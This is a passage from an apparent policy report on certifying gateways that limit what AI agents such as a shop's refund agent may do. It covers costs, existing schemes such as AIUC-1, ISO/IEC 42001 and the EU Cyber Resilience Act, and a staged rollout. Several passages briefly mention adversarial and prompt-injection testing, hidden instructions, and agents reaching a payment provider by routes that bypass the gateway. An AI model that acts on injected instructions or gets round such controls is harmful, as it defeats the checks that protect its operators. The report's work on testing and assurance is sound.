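No one has priced such a scheme, so any estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Testing a simple FIPS 140 module takes two to four months, and testing a gateway against six requirements might take about as long. If two evaluators worked full time for that period at an assumed $30,000 per person per month, the laboratory would charge $120,000 to $240,000. If the certification body charged about $20,000, slightly more than NIST's basic fee for a new module, the first certificate would cost $140,000 to $260,000. Vendors can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on Common Criteria evaluations, and a total towards the lower end of that range seems right for a narrow profile.

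Keeping the certificate would cost more than getting it. Suppose a vendor ships 12 releases a year, of which nine are minor and three need a partial retest.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 4 to 8 person-months, plus a $20,000 review | $140,000 to $260,000 |
| Nine minor updates a year | One laboratory day ($1,500) and NIST's $2,500 update fee for each | $36,000 |
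| Three partial retests a year | Two person-weeks ($15,000) and NIST's $5,500 fee for each | $61,500 |
| Three years in total | First evaluation and three years of updates | About $430,000 to $550,000 |

These figures leave out the vendor's own preparation, the yearly retest, the repeat evaluations by a second laboratory, and the new full evaluation due after three years. Without the change rule, every release would need a full evaluation, and the vendor would pay between $1.7 million and $3.1 million a year.

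The first certificate would probably take three to seven months from the day the laboratory receives the gateway, assuming the certification body needs one to three months for its review. A partial retest could take about a month.

#### Small vendors and open-source projects

Several widely used gateways are open source, and a volunteer project cannot pay $140,000. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

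Common Criteria allows someone other than the developer to order an evaluation. A bank that relies on an open-source gateway could pay for one, and every other user of the same build would benefit. The common fund could also charge large vendors more and use the surplus for projects without revenue. Projects that neither arrangement covers could run the public tests and publish a declaration that buyers can recheck.

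### What existing schemes could contribute

Several schemes already certify something close to an agent gateway. They differ in what they certify and in who has approved the assessors:

| Starting point | What it certifies | Who accredits the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | AIUC, which also owns the scheme |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | National accreditation bodies |
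| STAR for AI Level 2 | An organisation's AI management, plus its own answers about controls | National accreditation bodies, for the ISO/IEC 42001 part |
| AARM | A gateway or similar product | No accreditation in its published process |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The general security of a product sold in the EU | EU member states designate them |

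#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing how an agent behaves. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then go through thousands of adversarial prompts. One of KPMG's AI platforms went through more than 900 technical tests, some for prompt injection, before it was certified (KPMG, 2026).

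AIUC-1's weakness is that one company holds most of the roles. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. So when Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it was fully accredited for AIUC-1, the accreditation came from the scheme's owner. Mindgard says the auditor runs the technical tests, but Schellman, an auditor, agrees with Zeltser that AIUC runs them and says its own role is to collect evidence and write reports. Schellman's account is probably more reliable, since it carries out the audits.

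Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. But according to Mindgard, another insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns commissions, some of which may depend on the number of losses, so the incentive is real but weaker than it sounds.

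Under AIUC-1, a shop could have its whole refund agent tested with the gateway installed on the shop's own network. This would come closer to supporting claim 1 than a product certificate could. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the customer decides what the tests cover. Buyers would have to check that the scope includes the agent's other routes to the payment provider.

AIUC has also partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, the accountants' established review of a service provider's controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is being piloted and should launch fully in early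 2027. Accountants bring their profession's independence rules, but these help less if AIUC still accredits them for the AI part.

#### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 has the best-developed chain of checks. National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those certifiers must know about AI. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. But the certificate covers an organisation's policies and processes. A vendor with a sound process for managing AI risks could hold the certificate even if its gateway paid out $450.

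Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is a self-assessment questionnaire. Level 2, which *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* dates to November 2025, requires an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that has passed an automated scoring tool. The accredited certificate therefore covers management, while the organisation itself answers the questions about specific AI controls. The Alliance has also written rules for certification bodies that assess those controls during an ISO audit. Such an assessment would be a better check than automated scoring.

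These rules could give AARM a path to accredited assessment, because the Alliance's 2026 paper maps each AARM component to the Alliance's own catalogue of AI controls. But auditors might then check for AARM only in an organisation's documents and settings. They might confirm that a shop has a policy engine without sending it a refund request that it should block, so AARM also needs laboratory tests.

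#### NIST

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. According to NIST, the initiative also includes research on agent security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. This work could eventually help with claim 2, which depends on the caller's role.

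The initiative certifies nothing, but NIST has more of what a scheme needs than any other organisation. It already accredits laboratories through NVLAP and helps run FIPS 140 validation. It would be well suited to run the test suite, and perhaps the whole scheme, if Congress or a large buyer such as the Department of Defense wanted one. A government owner would be harder for vendors to capture, though slower and more exposed to changes in policy.

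#### Does EU law require outside assessment of a gateway?

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require most software sold in the EU to meet general security requirements. Manufacturers can usually assess their own products, but stricter rules apply to products the Act lists as "important". The Act classifies a product by its core function, and the lists do not mention agent gateways.

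The closest entry is probably firewalls and intrusion detection or prevention systems, because a gateway that inspects each message and blocks forbidden ones works much like an application firewall. This entry is in Class II, which always requires outside assessment. A vendor could argue instead that its gateway mainly manages agents' identities and permissions, which would place it with identity and privileged access management systems in Class I. Manufacturers of Class I products may assess their own products if they fully apply suitable EU-recognised standards or a certification scheme. If regulators decide that a gateway fits neither category, ordinary self-assessment is enough. Class II seems more likely for the refund gateway because its main job is to block calls.

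The Act has lighter rules for open-source software, and developers of important open-source products may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. The Act may not cover gateways that vendors offer only as a cloud service.

The Act sets general requirements, such as secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, so an assessment under it would not specifically check the refund limit. But a Class II manufacturer may be able to use an EU cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level instead of that assessment. If someone wrote the gateway profile for use under EUCC, one evaluation could both meet a legal duty and support claim 2. That would be the strongest commercial reason for a vendor to take part.

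### Levels for companies and levels for gateways

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test access to one system, and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
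| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to systems, internal documents and staff | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Adds inspections of hardware and premises, to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 within months, and described the top two levels as not yet feasible. The levels mainly measure how far an auditor has to take the company's word, which makes them easier to interpret than scales that also count features. Each level comes with a description of what it cannot detect, such as deliberate concealment at AAL-1. A gateway certificate should carry a similar statement, such as "did not test other routes to the payment provider".

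The levels do not transfer directly, because an audit of a model developer covers its security, its staff's decisions and systems that it never releases, while the refund gateway's buyer wants to know about one product. The name could also cause confusion, since OVERT already uses AAL-1 to AAL-4 for its own levels. At OVERT's AAL-3, the operator's own notary signs the gateway's receipts, while AAL-3 under the other proposal means that auditors have full access to the company for years.

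A gateway scheme may not need levels at first. A single certificate for the base profile, with any extra modules listed by name, would be harder to misread than another set of assurance levels.

### A staged path

Canada's national standards body tried a careful approach before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. IAF (2025), a newsletter of the association of accreditation bodies, describes a pilot with two tracks. One assessed an organisation's management against a draft of the standard, and the other reviewed AI products and services under draft rules for evidence and sampling. The pilot led to changes in the requirements, the guidance and the training of assessors. A gateway scheme could proceed in a similar way:

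1. **Public tests.** The owner publishes the six requirements, the automated tests and a standard form for declarations. Vendors test themselves, and the register shows clearly that they did.
2. **A pilot.** Two or three laboratories each test the same four or five gateways, without issuing certificates. They publish every disagreement.
3. **Accredited certificates.** An accreditation body approves laboratories and a certification body for the base profile.
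4. **Modules.** The owner adds modules for approvals, for checks at the customer's site and for stronger attackers.

The owner should move from the pilot to issuing certificates when the results justify it, not on a fixed date. Conditions might include that the laboratories reach the same verdict on at least nine tests in ten, and that at least three laboratories want to continue, since random assignment needs more than one laboratory to choose from.

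#### The case for not starting yet

The best argument for waiting is that the market is too small. Airia counted fewer than ten AARM-conformant platforms in August 2026. If ten vendors joined the scheme, the estimates above imply about $1.0 million to $1.4 million a year in laboratory fees, enough to employ three or four evaluators worldwide. If three laboratories shared that work, each would have about one evaluator. It would struggle to keep its skills current, and losing that person could halt its work.

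Methods for assessing AI systems are also new. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a prototype method on a document tagging tool and a housing allocation tool and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers want larger and longer studies. Their method covers how an organisation builds an AI system, so it is more relevant to the judge and the shop's procedures than to a fixed refund rule.

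A premature certificate could also do harm. Buyers might treat it as proof that the agent is safe, although the base profile does not cover hidden instructions and assumes that nothing bypasses the gateway. Established vendors could then use the certificate to keep out newer and better designs.

These are strong reasons not to issue certificates in 2027, but they apply much less to the first two stages. Public tests would help buyers immediately, even if no laboratory joined, and the pilot would show whether laboratories can agree before anyone depends on their verdicts. Existing security laboratories could also ease the problem of scale by sharing staff between gateways and other products.

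If the scheme is delayed, other labels will become established first. AIUC-1 is due to reach many more accountants in early 2027, and AARM's registry already lists more than 50 companies that nobody has tested. Once buyers have written those labels into their contracts, a better scheme will be harder to introduce. It makes sense to publish the tests and start the pilot now, but to issue certificates only if the laboratories agree with one another and enough vendors want to pay.
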